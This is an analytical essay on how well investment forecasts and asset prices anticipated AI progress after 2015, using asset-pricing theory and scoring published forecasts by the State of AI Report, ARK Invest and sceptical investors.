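# How well investors and asset prices anticipated AI progress after 2015

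## How a forecast or a price can be checked against AI progress

Investors express beliefs about artificial intelligence when they publish forecasts, trade funds that hold AI-related companies, and trade shares and government bonds whose value depends partly on how far and how soon AI advances. AI has advanced enormously since 2015, so more than a decade of these beliefs can now be compared with what happened. The comparison shows how well investors anticipated the progress. It is also relevant to some economists' proposal to use market prices as a forecast of when AI will transform the world economy.

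Four events serve as markers of AI progress in this period. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. DeepMind's chief executive wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) that this came a decade earlier than many had predicted. In May 2020 the laboratory OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). In November 2022 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it working with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous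 problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later.

The economists' proposal concerns something larger than any of these, which they call transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, meaning AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, AI would qualify if, for example, it could do the jobs that employed most full-time workers in 2016, at about the cost of a human. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, needed an effect that would show up in the bond market, so they defined it more strictly as AI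 that either pushes growth in world output above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, require only a large and sustained effect on living standards, whether through consumption or existential risk.

On the strict definition, transformative AI has not arrived by 2026, because world output is growing far more slowly than 30% a year and humanity has not gone extinct. This limits what can be checked against the past decade. Anyone can compare a 2016 share price with what the company had earned from AI by 2026. But if a 2016 bond yield implied no transformation within thirty years, that has held for the first ten years and can't yet be checked for the other twenty.

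### How a belief gets into a price

A share is a claim on whatever the company will pay its owners in future. A buyer offers less than the full expected sum, partly because the money arrives late and partly because it may not arrive at all. Economists put both reasons into one formula, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013) sets out as background to that year's Nobel prize in economics:

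price today = E[m × x]

Here x is the asset's dividend next period plus its resale price, and E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. The discount weight m is the value today of one unit of money in a given future. It is small in futures where investors are rich and an extra dollar matters little, and large in futures where they are poor. The same m applies to every asset. A share that pays off mostly in good times therefore sells for less than a plain forecast of its payments would suggest, and its holders earn a higher return on average, with the extra return called the risk premium.

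A belief about AI can affect prices through either the payoff, x, or the discount factor, m. An investor who decides that data centers will need more chips raises their estimate of x for chipmakers. Deciding that AI will make the whole population much richer, or may kill it, changes m, which affects the price of every asset.

A share price depends on both expected growth and the return investors require. Suppose a share will pay 1 next year, the payment will then grow by 3% a year forever, and investors require an 8% return. The share is worth 1 / (0.08 − 0.03), or 20. If good AI news raises expected growth to 4%, the share is worth 25, but it is also worth 25 if expected growth stays at 3% and the required return falls to 7%. An observer who sees only the price cannot tell which changed. If the news raises expected growth and the required return by one percentage point each, the price does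 not change. This is one reason Chow and colleagues think shares are a poor gauge of AI timelines, meaning beliefs about when AI of a given ability will arrive. Another is that fear of extinction would push share prices down, while hopes of growth might push them up.

Government bonds are simpler to analyze. A bond that pays a fixed sum on a fixed date has no uncertain profits to estimate, so, as Andrews and Farboodi point out, its price is the expected value of m. Traders usually quote this price as a yield, the annual return to a buyer who holds the bond to the end. A bond that pays 100 in ten years and sells for 80 today yields about 2.3%. Yields rise when people expect to be richer later or doubt that they will survive, because both give them less reason to save. Other uncertainty about the future lowers yields because it leads people to save more. Economists express the effects of growth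 and impatience in the Ramsey rule. A belief about AI therefore affects Treasury yields only if it changes what people expect for the whole economy.

An ordinary bond pays in dollars whose future value is unknown, so part of its yield compensates for expected inflation. The rest is the real interest rate, which economists used to have to estimate. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) offer a more direct measure. The US Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)* explains that their principal moves with the Consumer Price Index and that they pay a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted principal. After a year of 3% inflation, 1,000 dollars of principal becomes 1,030. Buyers don't need to guess at inflation, so the market yield on TIPS is close to a real interest rate. In a January 2023 version of their argument, posted on an online forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish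 acknowledge that risk premiums, thin trading and details of the bonds' design all distort the figure.

### What an efficient market would and would not do

The standard reason to expect prices to carry good information about AI is competition among traders. A trader who learns something that makes a share worth more will buy it until the price has risen to match. In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama gave the idea its usual form, calling a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Cochrane (2013), in *Eugene Fama*, stresses that this is a narrow claim, which implies that price movements should be unpredictable and that nobody should reliably beat the market with information others already have. A crash does not refute it if nobody could have predicted the crash, and neither does a boom.

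The claim is also hard to test. To show that a price ignored some information, a researcher has to know what return investors should have expected for the risk they took, and that requires a theory of m. If the returns look wrong, the market may have mispriced the asset or the theory may be wrong. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces this point, known as the joint hypothesis problem, to the same 1970 article by Fama. The problem affects any judgment about whether AI shares were too cheap in 2015 or too expensive in 2026.

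Fama and others found very little in short-run share returns that anyone could have predicted, but returns over several years are somewhat predictable. When American shares have been expensive relative to their dividends, returns over the next seven years have tended to be low. Cochrane adds that the expensive periods did not lead to higher dividends or profits. For the market as a whole, then, high prices have mostly meant that investors accepted lower returns. Fama attributes this to changes in the premium people demand for bearing risk, while others attribute it to over-optimism in booms. Either way, a high valuation is weak evidence that large profits are coming.

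### Capability, revenue and returns

"AI got better", "AI made money" and "AI investors did well" are separate claims, and any one can be true while the other two are false. Commentators often infer each from the one before.

AlphaGo was a landmark in what AI could do, but its direct reward was a one-million-dollar prize, which DeepMind gave to charity. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research release when it launched in November 2022. OpenAI was a private company, so members of the public who understood exactly what ChatGPT meant could not buy its shares. To invest on that understanding, they also had to forecast which listed companies would benefit.

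Even a company that creates great value usually keeps little of it. The economist William Nordhaus studied the American economy from 1948 to 2001 and concluded in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that producers kept only a tiny part of the social gains from new technology, while most went to consumers.

*Who Gains from Innovation?*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total value their innovations create. It also reports that shares in "new economy" firms gained about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. The economist William Nordhaus could justify that gain with generous assumptions about productivity growth, provided the firms kept 90% of the value they created. The 2.2% is an average over a whole economy, and a firm with few rivals can keep far more. But it does mean that an investor can correctly forecast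 AI's usefulness and still know rather little about profits.

A company's revenue can grow for decades without rewarding shareholders who paid too much for their shares. Cisco, which makes equipment that routes internet traffic, is the usual example. According to *Cisco Stock Hits New All-Time High* (2025), a post on the technology news site Slashdot, the company's revenue has nearly quintupled since 1999 and its earnings per share have grown eightfold. Yet Fortune (2026) reports that its shares took until December 2025 to return to their 2000 high. Buyers at that high paid more than 200 times annual earnings, and by the time the price recovered, earnings growth had brought the multiple down to around 25. Those buyers were right about the internet and Cisco's place in it, but they still lost money after inflation.

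Returns can also run ahead of both AI capability and revenue. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI shares as insurance against a sudden leap in AI. The leap raises total output by half, but most of the gain goes to the owners of private AI companies, and the typical investor's consumption falls by a quarter. Listed AI shares do well when this happens, so investors pay extra for them. With a 1% chance of the leap in each period, AI shares trade at roughly twice the multiple of dividends that other shares do. The figures are illustrative and don't measure investors' beliefs. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and the specification, and AI agents wrote the rest of the paper. His preface notes an error in one of the paper's results, though not in the one about prices. The model shows that a small probability of a leap can double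 a share's price without changing anyone's forecast of the most likely outcome.

Nvidia, whose chips train many of these models, is a poor guide to other cases because it is the one where capability, revenue and returns all rose together.

### What a twentyfold gain shows

Suppose a share trades at 2 and will be worth 40 if there is an AI boom and 1 if the world carries on as usual. Ignoring discounting and risk, the price should equal the average of the two values, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability of a boom, then 40p + (1 − p) = 2, so p = 1/39, or about 2.6%. This is the price's implied expectation, meaning the belief that would justify the price under these assumptions. If the boom then happens, anyone who bought at 2 has 20 times their money.

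The gain does show that buyers had not fully expected the boom. Had they been sure of it, they would have bid the share up to 40 beforehand. An ordinary reward for risk cannot fill the gap. If the rise took ten years, it came to about 35% a year, whereas a required return of 15% a year, which would be high for a large listed company, accounts for only a fourfold rise. The more likely buyers think the boom, the less there is left to gain when it happens:

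| Chance of a boom in buyers' minds | Price before | Gain if the boom comes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 2.0 | 20 times |
| 10% | 4.9 | 8.2 times |
| 25% | 10.8 | 3.7 times |
| 50% | 20.5 | 2.0 times |
| 100% | 40.0 | none |

The boom alone doesn't show whether 2.6% was a bad estimate. Suppose buyers pay 2 for each of 39 such shares, and each share has an independent 1-in-39 chance of reaching 40 and otherwise ends at 1. The shares cost 78 in total. On average, one reaches 40 and the other 38 end at 1, which also makes 78. The buyers priced every share correctly, yet at least one share will usually rise twentyfold. The boom is some evidence for a rival forecast of 20%, which gave it about eight times as high a probability. It is stronger evidence for a forecast of 100%, though whoever made that forecast may have been reckless.

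AI shares do not provide many independent tests of whether investors priced AI progress well. Their returns depend on the same event, so fifty of them rising at once is closer to one observation than to fifty. A long rise in one share doesn't add much evidence either. A share that goes from 2 to 40 will seem to beat expectations for years, even if every price along the way was reasonable given what buyers knew that day.

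The 2.6% also depends on the assumptions set aside at the start, and changing them can move the implied chance by a factor of more than ten. If the boom cuts the typical buyer's consumption by a quarter, as in Chen's model, and buyers are as averse to risk as Chen assumes, a dollar in the boom is worth about 3.2 times a dollar in the ordinary world. The same price of 2 then implies a chance of only 0.8%. If the boom instead makes the buyer 50% richer, a dollar in it is worth about a fifth as much as a dollar in the ordinary world, and the implied chance is 12%. If buyers won't know the outcome for ten years and require a return of 7% a year while they wait, a price of 2 implies a chance of about 7.5%.

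Real cases are even harder because nobody can observe what an AI company would be worth if AI had stalled after 2015. Any estimate of that value is a guess, and the chance implied by the company's price also depends on it.

### Scoring an old forecast fairly

A fair check fixes two dates, the date of the forecast and the date on which it is judged. Choosing the second date after the fact can produce almost any verdict. A buyer of Cisco shares in the mid-1990s looked brilliant in early 2000 and much less so after the crash. Judging AI investments in December 2026 has the same problem, because an AI company's share price is itself a forecast. Revenue already earned is more reliable evidence than market value and deserves more trust where the two disagree.

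The check should also use only what people could have known on the first date. In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo's victory, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He cited a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer gave a 10% chance of machines able to do most human jobs by 2024. So investors at the time could have known about the possibility. But the same essay quotes the prominent researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Karnofsky himself thought the surveys unreliable. He relied more on conversations with a few technical advisers, among them Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found Anthropic. Karnofsky described these advisers as junior researchers and an unrepresentative sample, and warned against relying on them too heavily, although Amodei looks in hindsight like the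 right person to have asked.

A forecast also needs a simple benchmark. For a fund or a share, the benchmark is the return on a broad market index over the same dates. A fund that doubled while the market tripled did badly, however persuasive its argument about AI. For a published prediction, the benchmark is what a reader would have predicted by extending the existing trend or assuming no change. Without a benchmark, a 2016 forecast that AI would improve would count as a success even though it gave readers almost no information.

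The most common error is to start from the investors and forecasters who turned out to be right. Econlib, an economics reference site, quotes Fama's complaint that among critics who keep calling the market overpriced, those whose warnings come true get "anointed" and the rest are ignored. The same thing happens with optimists. Cochrane recommends looking at all the managers and all their predictions, and judging skill by some measure fixed in advance. For AI, that means counting the investor who bought a robotics company in 2016 and lost most of the money as well as the one who bought Nvidia, and counting the other predictions made by whoever was right about ChatGPT.

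## What investors forecast in print, and how it turned out

Cochrane recommends counting every prediction, but most investors who write about AI don't keep a list of theirs. Nathan Benaich, founder of the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, and ARK Invest, an American fund manager led by Cathie Wood, have left usable records. Benaich publishes an annual survey of AI and ends it with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. ARK has published a yearly report called Big Ideas since 2017, and its AI forecasts are mostly estimates of how large a market will be five, ten or fifteen years later.

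Predictions with a one-year deadline are easier to check than forecasts of market size in 2030, so the two should be judged separately. A one-year prediction names an event that either happens in time or doesn't, whereas a 2030 market size depends on a chain of assumptions, and the firm has usually published a different number long before anyone can check the first.

### Predictions with a one-year deadline

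Benaich wrote his survey with Ian Hogarth from 2018 to 2022 and has been its sole author since. The State of AI Report (2026) gives its grading rules in an audit of its own record. Each prediction has to name an event, a threshold and a deadline, so that a reader can check it within about a year. The next year's report grades it as a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a one-line reason. A partial means that the prediction was right in direction but a stated condition failed, for instance because the event was larger or smaller than predicted or involved a different company. The report promises never to edit a prediction's wording or quietly revise a verdict.

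They have graded 69 forecasts from the 2018 to 2025 reports as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

| Report year | Hits | Partials | Misses | All graded | Full hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 63% | 69% |
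| 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 20% | 45% |

The 2025 batch did worst on full hits, with two out of ten. Several of its predictions required two events to happen. One was that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents and that spending on agent advertising would reach $5 billion. Another was that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court would strike the order down. If the two events are independent and each has a 50% chance, the prediction has a 25% chance of fully coming true. Half credit partly masks this effect, because a prediction can earn it when only one part comes true.

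The forecasters argue that their 48% hit rate shouldn't be compared with a coin flip, because most of their predictions concern events that rarely happen in any given year. That is fair for many of the predictions but not all. In 2019, for example, they predicted that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles that year, and the leader, Waymo, drove 1.45 million. In 2023 they predicted little progress on global AI governance beyond voluntary commitments. They also never attach probabilities to their predictions, so nobody can tell from this record how good they are. Getting half right would be very good if each event had a 20% chance of happening, but poor if each had an 80% chance.

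The individual predictions are more informative than the average, because some that were graded as misses looked better later. In October 2023 Benaich predicted that within a year some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. He graded this a miss in 2024, adding "let's give it another year", and in his audit he describes it as since overtaken by events. In the 2018 report, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They graded this a miss because it hadn't happened by the middle of 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. An investor with a five-year horizon who acted on either prediction would have been right about what was coming.

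A third early prediction, in the 2021 report, was that Anthropic, then less than a year old, would within twelve months publish research on the level of GPT or AlphaGo and become a "third pole" of research toward general AI. The prediction turned out wrong in 2022. Williams reported that Anthropic's Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The clearest success came in October 2024, when Benaich predicted that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on a range of reasoning tests. OpenAI had released o1 only a month earlier, and the prediction contradicted the view that the leading laboratory would keep its advantage for years. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek produced such a model within three months, according to the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, where Benaich considers this his hardest prediction.

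The worst recent miss was Benaich's October 2024 prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as companies struggled to find paying customers. He reasoned from self-driving cars. His firm's newsletter, Air Street Press, pointed out that Waymo had needed fifteen years and more than ten billion dollars to get going. But funding for humanoids rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, and Figure's valuation rose from $2.6 billion to $39 billion in nineteen months. In the State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids*, Benaich explains that he had expected investors to wait for evidence of sales. Instead, they invested on the chance that better AI models would turn robots into a general platform, which could be worthwhile even if the chance was small. His doubts about the product may still prove right, since Figure doesn't yet have the customers to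 justify its valuation.

### Which subjects the authors predict best

In July 2026 the authors sorted the 59 forecasts then graded, those from 2018 to 2024, by topic.

| Topic | Hits | Partials | Misses | All graded | Full hits only | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 70% | 75% |
| Policy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| Biology | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 67% | 67% |
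| Safety | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| Media | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| Research | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 56% | 63% |
| Hardware | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 38% | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25% | 38% |
| Investment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25% | 38% |

They conclude that they are better at predicting technology and its builders than at predicting dealmakers and governments. But investment and geopolitics have only four forecasts each, too few to establish the striking result that a venture capitalist is weakest on investment. Changing one verdict from miss to hit would raise either score by 25 points. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time has a nearly one-in-five chance of getting at most one of four right.

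The categories are also loose. The failed humanoid forecast was only about investment but is counted under industry. Moving it would cut the investment score to 30% and raise industry to 83%. The full list of verdicts in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) provides a larger sample of 59 forecasts. About 17 depend on a funding round, takeover, stock listing or company valuation, whatever category they were filed under. Those score 47% with half credit, against 64% for the other 42. The gap is consistent with the State of AI Report's conclusion, but it could be due to chance in samples this small.

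### How generous the self-grading is

The authors tell readers to be suspicious of the predictions they graded as partials, but some of the ones they graded as hits deserve more suspicion. In 2021 they predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best score on ImageNet, a standard test, with a tenth as many parameters. They graded this a hit, citing a model that scored 89.53% against the record of 90.88%, with about a fifth as many parameters. That model met neither condition, so by their own definition the prediction was a partial.

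Four more hits look doubtful:

- The 2020 report predicted the first model with 10 trillion parameters. The authors accepted a Microsoft demonstration that its software could train models of that size.
- The 2021 report predicted that AI agents using a certain design would surpass human performance in large, rich game worlds. The reason given for the hit is that two projects made "progress in this direction".
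- The 2023 report predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the American top ten or Spotify's list of 2024's top hits. Benaich cited a song from April 2023, six months before he made the prediction, and another that reached number 27 in Germany.
- The 2023 report also predicted that a large AI company would buy a maker of chips for running AI models. The scorecard notes that the 2024 report broadened this to "acquires or builds", which is hard to square with the promise never to edit the wording.

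Downgrading all five to partials cuts the rate of full hits from 48% to 41% and the half-credit score from 57% to 54%. Counting all five as misses lowers the half-credit score to 50%. The generous grading therefore changes the overall results only a little.

Benaich also graded one of his own predictions too harshly. In 2023 he predicted that financial institutions would start lending against AI chips, and a year later he recorded a miss because there was "no debt route yet". But the cloud company CoreWeave had already borrowed $7.5 billion against its chips in May 2024, from lenders led by Blackstone.

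Benaich's firm invests in AI companies, and *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 report, notes that he acknowledges conflicts of interest without specifying them. These conflicts probably affect which predictions he makes more than how he grades them. One of the nine open forecasts for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027" (artificial general intelligence). It sets no threshold, so whoever grades it will first have to decide what counts as AGI.

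### Market sizes for AI chips

Banks were publishing market sizes for AI before ARK started. In November 2015, Bank of America Merrill Lynch's *Robot Revolution* projected a market of about $153 billion for robots and AI by 2020, including $70 billion for AI-based analysis. It is difficult to say whether the projection was accurate because it didn't define the market. In August 2020, the research firm IDC published two figures for that year, $50 billion for spending on AI and $156 billion for the AI market including related software, hardware and services. The bank's AI figure was 40% too high by the first count and less than half the market's size by the second.

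ARK's chip forecasts are easier to score because they cover AI accelerators, which are processors built or adapted for AI work. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2019* assumed that accelerators would grow from 5% of total server spending in 2018 to 30% in 2028, adding over $30 billion of revenue. *Big Ideas 2020* forecast that accelerator sales would rise from $4 billion to $18 billion in 2024, and *Big Ideas 2021* forecast $22 billion in 2025 and $41 billion in 2030.

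All three forecasts were much too low. Nvidia alone reported $115 billion of data-center revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. About $13 billion of that came from networking equipment. The rest was more than five times what ARK, one of the most enthusiastic AI investors, had forecast for the whole industry in 2024, and more than double its forecast for 2030.

ARK's forecast would have been somewhat closer if it had extended the past growth rate. By ARK's own figures, spending on AI processors grew 50% a year from 2016 to 2020, but the firm assumed growth would slow to about 33%. Growth of 50% a year would have put 2025 spending at $38 billion instead of the $22 billion it forecast. That is still far below actual spending, so the boom was more than a continuation of the trend.

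In late November 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, ARK Invest raised its forecast of AI hardware revenue in 2030 to $1.7 trillion. That is about forty times the accelerator figure it had published less than two years earlier, though the new category was broader. ARK had first estimated what share of server budgets AI chips might take, but now it estimated how much hardware AI would need, based on the value of the office work it might do. ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) lowered the figure to $1.3 trillion. In a talk on the 2026 edition, which Interactive Brokers published, the firm put spending on data centers at about $500 billion a year and expected it to reach $1.4 trillion by 2030. It is too early to judge these forecasts.

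### The cost of training

In its 2021 report, ARK made its best AI forecast with a target date, predicting that the cost of training the most advanced models would rise a hundredfold, from about $1 million to more than $100 million by 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so costs reached that level two years early.

Extrapolating ARK's trends would have overestimated training costs. ARK reported that models were growing tenfold each year while the cost of training a model of a given size fell by 37% a year. At those rates, the largest training run would cost 6.3 times as much each year, and a $1 million cost would reach about $10 billion after five years. ARK's analysts judged that this couldn't last, and their chart gave a range from $100 million to over $1 billion. They correctly forecast that growth in training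 costs would slow, but mistakenly forecast the same for chip sales.

The same trend was too slow for Benaich's billion-dollar prediction, which allowed only twelve months. ARK's forecast succeeded partly because it allowed five years and set a lower threshold. A forecast of "more than $100 million by 2025" is correct whether the event happens in 2022 or in the last week of 2025.

ARK Invest has been less consistent about how fast costs fall for a model of fixed ability. In 2023 it calculated that the price of matching GPT-3 had dropped from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, or about 70% a year, and expected this to continue through 2030. At that rate, matching GPT-3 would cost about $30 in 2030. In the 2024 edition, the firm raised the rate to 75% a year and attributed half of the decline to cheaper hardware and half to better methods. Neither forecast period has ended yet.

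### Robotaxis

ARK's optimism hurt its record most on robotaxis. *Mobility-As-A-Service* (Keeney 2017), a paper for the firm, forecast that commercial driverless taxis would arrive in 2019 and become the dominant way to travel door to door by the late 2020s. The 2019 report forecast that fully autonomous cars would be on the market before 2020 and that the platforms running them would be worth $4 trillion by 2023.

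Waymo began charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, but with safety drivers in the cars, and it didn't open driverless rides to the general public there until October 2020. No robotaxi business was worth anything near $4 trillion in 2023. Investors valued Waymo, the leader, at about $45 billion in late 2024.

ARK predicted that a robotaxi ride would cost about 25 cents a mile, but it kept pushing back the date. Its 2019 chart gave 2021, and a later version, which MSCI reproduced, gave 2025. *Autonomous Mobility* (Keeney, 2022) gave 2030, so the target date had moved back nine years in about three and a half years. The 2024 report kept 2030 but doubled the average price to 50 cents. Each chart looks much like the one before it, so a reader who saw only one would not know that the forecast had already failed.

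The 2021 report handled uncertainty better. It estimated that robotaxis could cover nearly 20% of urban miles in North America by 2025 if Tesla launched a service successfully in 2022, and gave Tesla a 30% chance of doing so. If only Waymo or General Motors succeeded, it put the share at no more than about 1%. Tesla did not launch until June 2025, when it began a small service in Austin with an employee in each car. The lower forecast therefore applied, and it was correct. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 127 million miles in total by September 2025, while 1% of American urban driving is over 20 billion miles a year.

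That forecast would have been respectable if ARK had kept to it. But in the same report, ARK also estimated that robotaxi platforms would earn $190 billion in 2025, without giving a probability, so readers could choose either number.

### Revenue from AI software

The boldest of ARK's projections have the furthest to go. In 2022 ARK Invest started from a McKinsey scenario in which AI automates 15% of work tasks by 2030 and argued that the share could be much higher, because AI methods and hardware were improving together. This led to a forecast that AI software could bring in up to $14 trillion a year by 2030. The 2024 report has $13 trillion, with a table showing how the total depends on two assumptions. The numbers in that table fit a simple formula:

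revenue = wage bill × productivity multiple × share kept by software companies

The wage bill of the world's office and professional workers is roughly $29 trillion in this calculation. With a multiple of 4.5 and a share of 10%, revenue is $13 trillion. With 2.5 and 1% it is $0.7 trillion, and with 6.5 and 20% it is $37 trillion. The highest figure is about fifty times the lowest, so the $13 trillion figure is less of a forecast than it appears.

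Both assumptions can be challenged. The 10% share is far above the 2.2% that innovators have kept on average across the American economy, and at 2.2% the central case falls to about $2.9 trillion. The formula also values all the additional work at existing wages, but if AI lets lawyers produce several times as many contracts, the price of a contract will probably fall. Fuller Treacy Money's *Big Ideas 2023* raises a more basic objection, that ARK gives little attention to where the money for such growth would come from.

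AI revenue was small when ARK made these forecasts, and has grown quickly. Sixteen AI companies had combined annualized revenue of nearly $18.5 billion in August 2025, according to *The Year AI Went Industrial*. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion, according to the writer Benjamin Todd. Revenue would have to more than triple every year for four years to reach $13 trillion by the middle of 2030. ARK seems to have lowered its expectations. Another ARK projection, on Interactive Brokers' site, puts all software spending in 2030 at between $3 trillion and almost $7 trillion, depending on how eagerly companies adopt AI.

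ARK's most ambitious forecast for the economy, in its 2024 report, is that world growth will rise above 7% a year by 2030. That is well below the 30% a year that Chow and colleagues require in their strict definition of transformative AI.

| Published | ARK's claim | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Commercial robotaxis | 2019 | Paid rides near Phoenix, with safety drivers |
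| 2019 | Robotaxi platforms worth $4 trillion | 2023 | Missed by a wide margin |
| 2020 | AI accelerator sales of $18 billion | 2024 | More than five times too low |
| 2021 | AI processor sales of $22 billion | 2025 | Far too low; passed two years early |
| 2021 | Top training run costs over $100 million | 2025 | Correct, reached by 2023 |
| 2021 | Robotaxis near 20% of urban miles if Tesla launches in 2022 | 2025 | Tesla did not launch in 2022 |
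| 2021 | Robotaxi platforms earn $190 billion a year | 2025 | Missed by a wide margin |
| 2021 | AI accelerator sales of $41 billion | 2030 | Not due; already passed |
| 2024 | AI software revenue of $13 trillion | 2030 | Not due |
| 2024 | AI hardware spending of $1.3 trillion | 2030 | Not due |
| 2024 | About 100 million robotaxis | 2030 | Not due |
| 2021 | Deep learning adds $30 trillion to share values | 2036–2041 | Not due |

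### The sceptics' forecasts

Sceptical investors also made arguments that can be checked. The best known is by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, in *AI's $200B Question* (2023) and *AI's $600B Question* (2024). He calculated how much revenue AI would need to earn back the money spent on chips. In 2023, Nvidia was selling about $50 billion of AI chips a year. Cahn doubled this to $100 billion because chips make up about half the cost of a data center, then doubled it again to $200 billion because the companies that rent the computing power need a profit margin. Even on generous assumptions about what AI products were earning, $125 billion was missing. By June 2024, chip sales were heading for $150 billion a year, which raised the required revenue to $600 billion and the gap to $500 billion.

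In dollars, a gap remains between AI revenue and the revenue needed to justify the spending. Todd's $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic leaves out a lot of AI revenue at larger companies, but even several times that amount would only approach Cahn's 2024 figure, and spending has risen since. If data centers now cost $500 billion a year, as ARK estimates, doubling that to allow for the margin gives required revenue of about $1 trillion. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI, so the true figure is lower.

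But revenue is growing much faster than the essays led readers to expect. The 2023 requirement of $200 billion looked remote when OpenAI was earning little more than $1 billion a year, and it looks ordinary now. Cahn's method compares a year's spending with a year's revenue, but a data center produces revenue for several years, so a large gap is normal while an industry is growing this fast. Cahn expected AI to create a great deal of value and never claimed that the revenue wouldn't come, but he warned that many investors would lose money along the way. Nobody can judge that warning until the present building boom ends.

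Goldman Sachs collected stronger doubts in *Gen AI* (2024). Jim Covello, its head of global equity research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve to justify about a trillion dollars of planned spending, and argued that the technology wasn't designed for complex problems. His judgment of the technology now looks wrong, since two years later a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. But the proof brings in very little money, so it doesn't settle his question about profit. The report also included the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise American output by only about 0.9% over ten years, and a Goldman economist's estimate of 6.1%. Both forecasts run to 2034.

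In late 2025, Sequoia Capital predicted that 2026 would be a "Year of Delays" for both data centers and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Data centers take about two years to build, and some projects had already reported delays. Sequoia expected AGI to be delayed because well-known figures in Silicon Valley had pushed back their predicted dates during the second half of 2025. At least one investor's forecast has since moved earlier, as Benaich's "AGI 2027" shows.

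### Direction, timing, size and profit

Investors who forecast AI progress in print mostly got its direction right. They expected larger training runs, heavy spending on computing, big technology companies buying into AI laboratories and chips becoming a matter of foreign policy, and all of that happened. The exceptions are Benaich's wrong forecast about humanoid robots and Covello's view of the technology. Direction was the easy part to predict, though, because by 2019 the computing used in the largest training runs had already been growing tenfold a year for some time.

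Timing was worse. The State of AI audit attributes most misses to predicting things too soon, and the robotaxi forecasts were years too early. The chip forecasts erred in the other direction, with ARK's forecast for 2030 coming true about six years ahead of schedule. The direction of the error seems to depend on the kind of progress. Robotaxis had to be safe on real streets, city by city, while companies could simply order more chips. Two firms and a few dozen scored claims are too few to establish a rule, and humanoid robots may be the next test.

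Investors found market size the hardest thing to forecast. In the same report, ARK's estimates were five times too low for accelerators and far too high for robotaxis. These errors don't cancel out for an investor, because the money is invested according to whichever forecast the fund follows.

Both firms did identify one of the main winners. ARK predicted in its 2021 report that GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, would keep dominating the accelerator market for the next five years, and Benaich predicted in 2024 that challengers would fail to dent Nvidia's position. These forecasts count against the common view that investors can foresee a technology but never who will profit from it. Being right didn't necessarily make the firms money, though. In *8 Big Claims in Cathie Wood's ARK Invest Outlook*, written for the fund-research firm Morningstar, Johnson (2024) counted ARK's funds among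 the poorest performers of the previous decade.

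## Funds sold as a way to invest in AI

An investor who agreed with a forecast about AI still had to decide what to buy. Fund companies offer to make that decision through thematic funds, which buy shares linked to a single theme. Most American thematic funds are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose own shares trade on a stock exchange.

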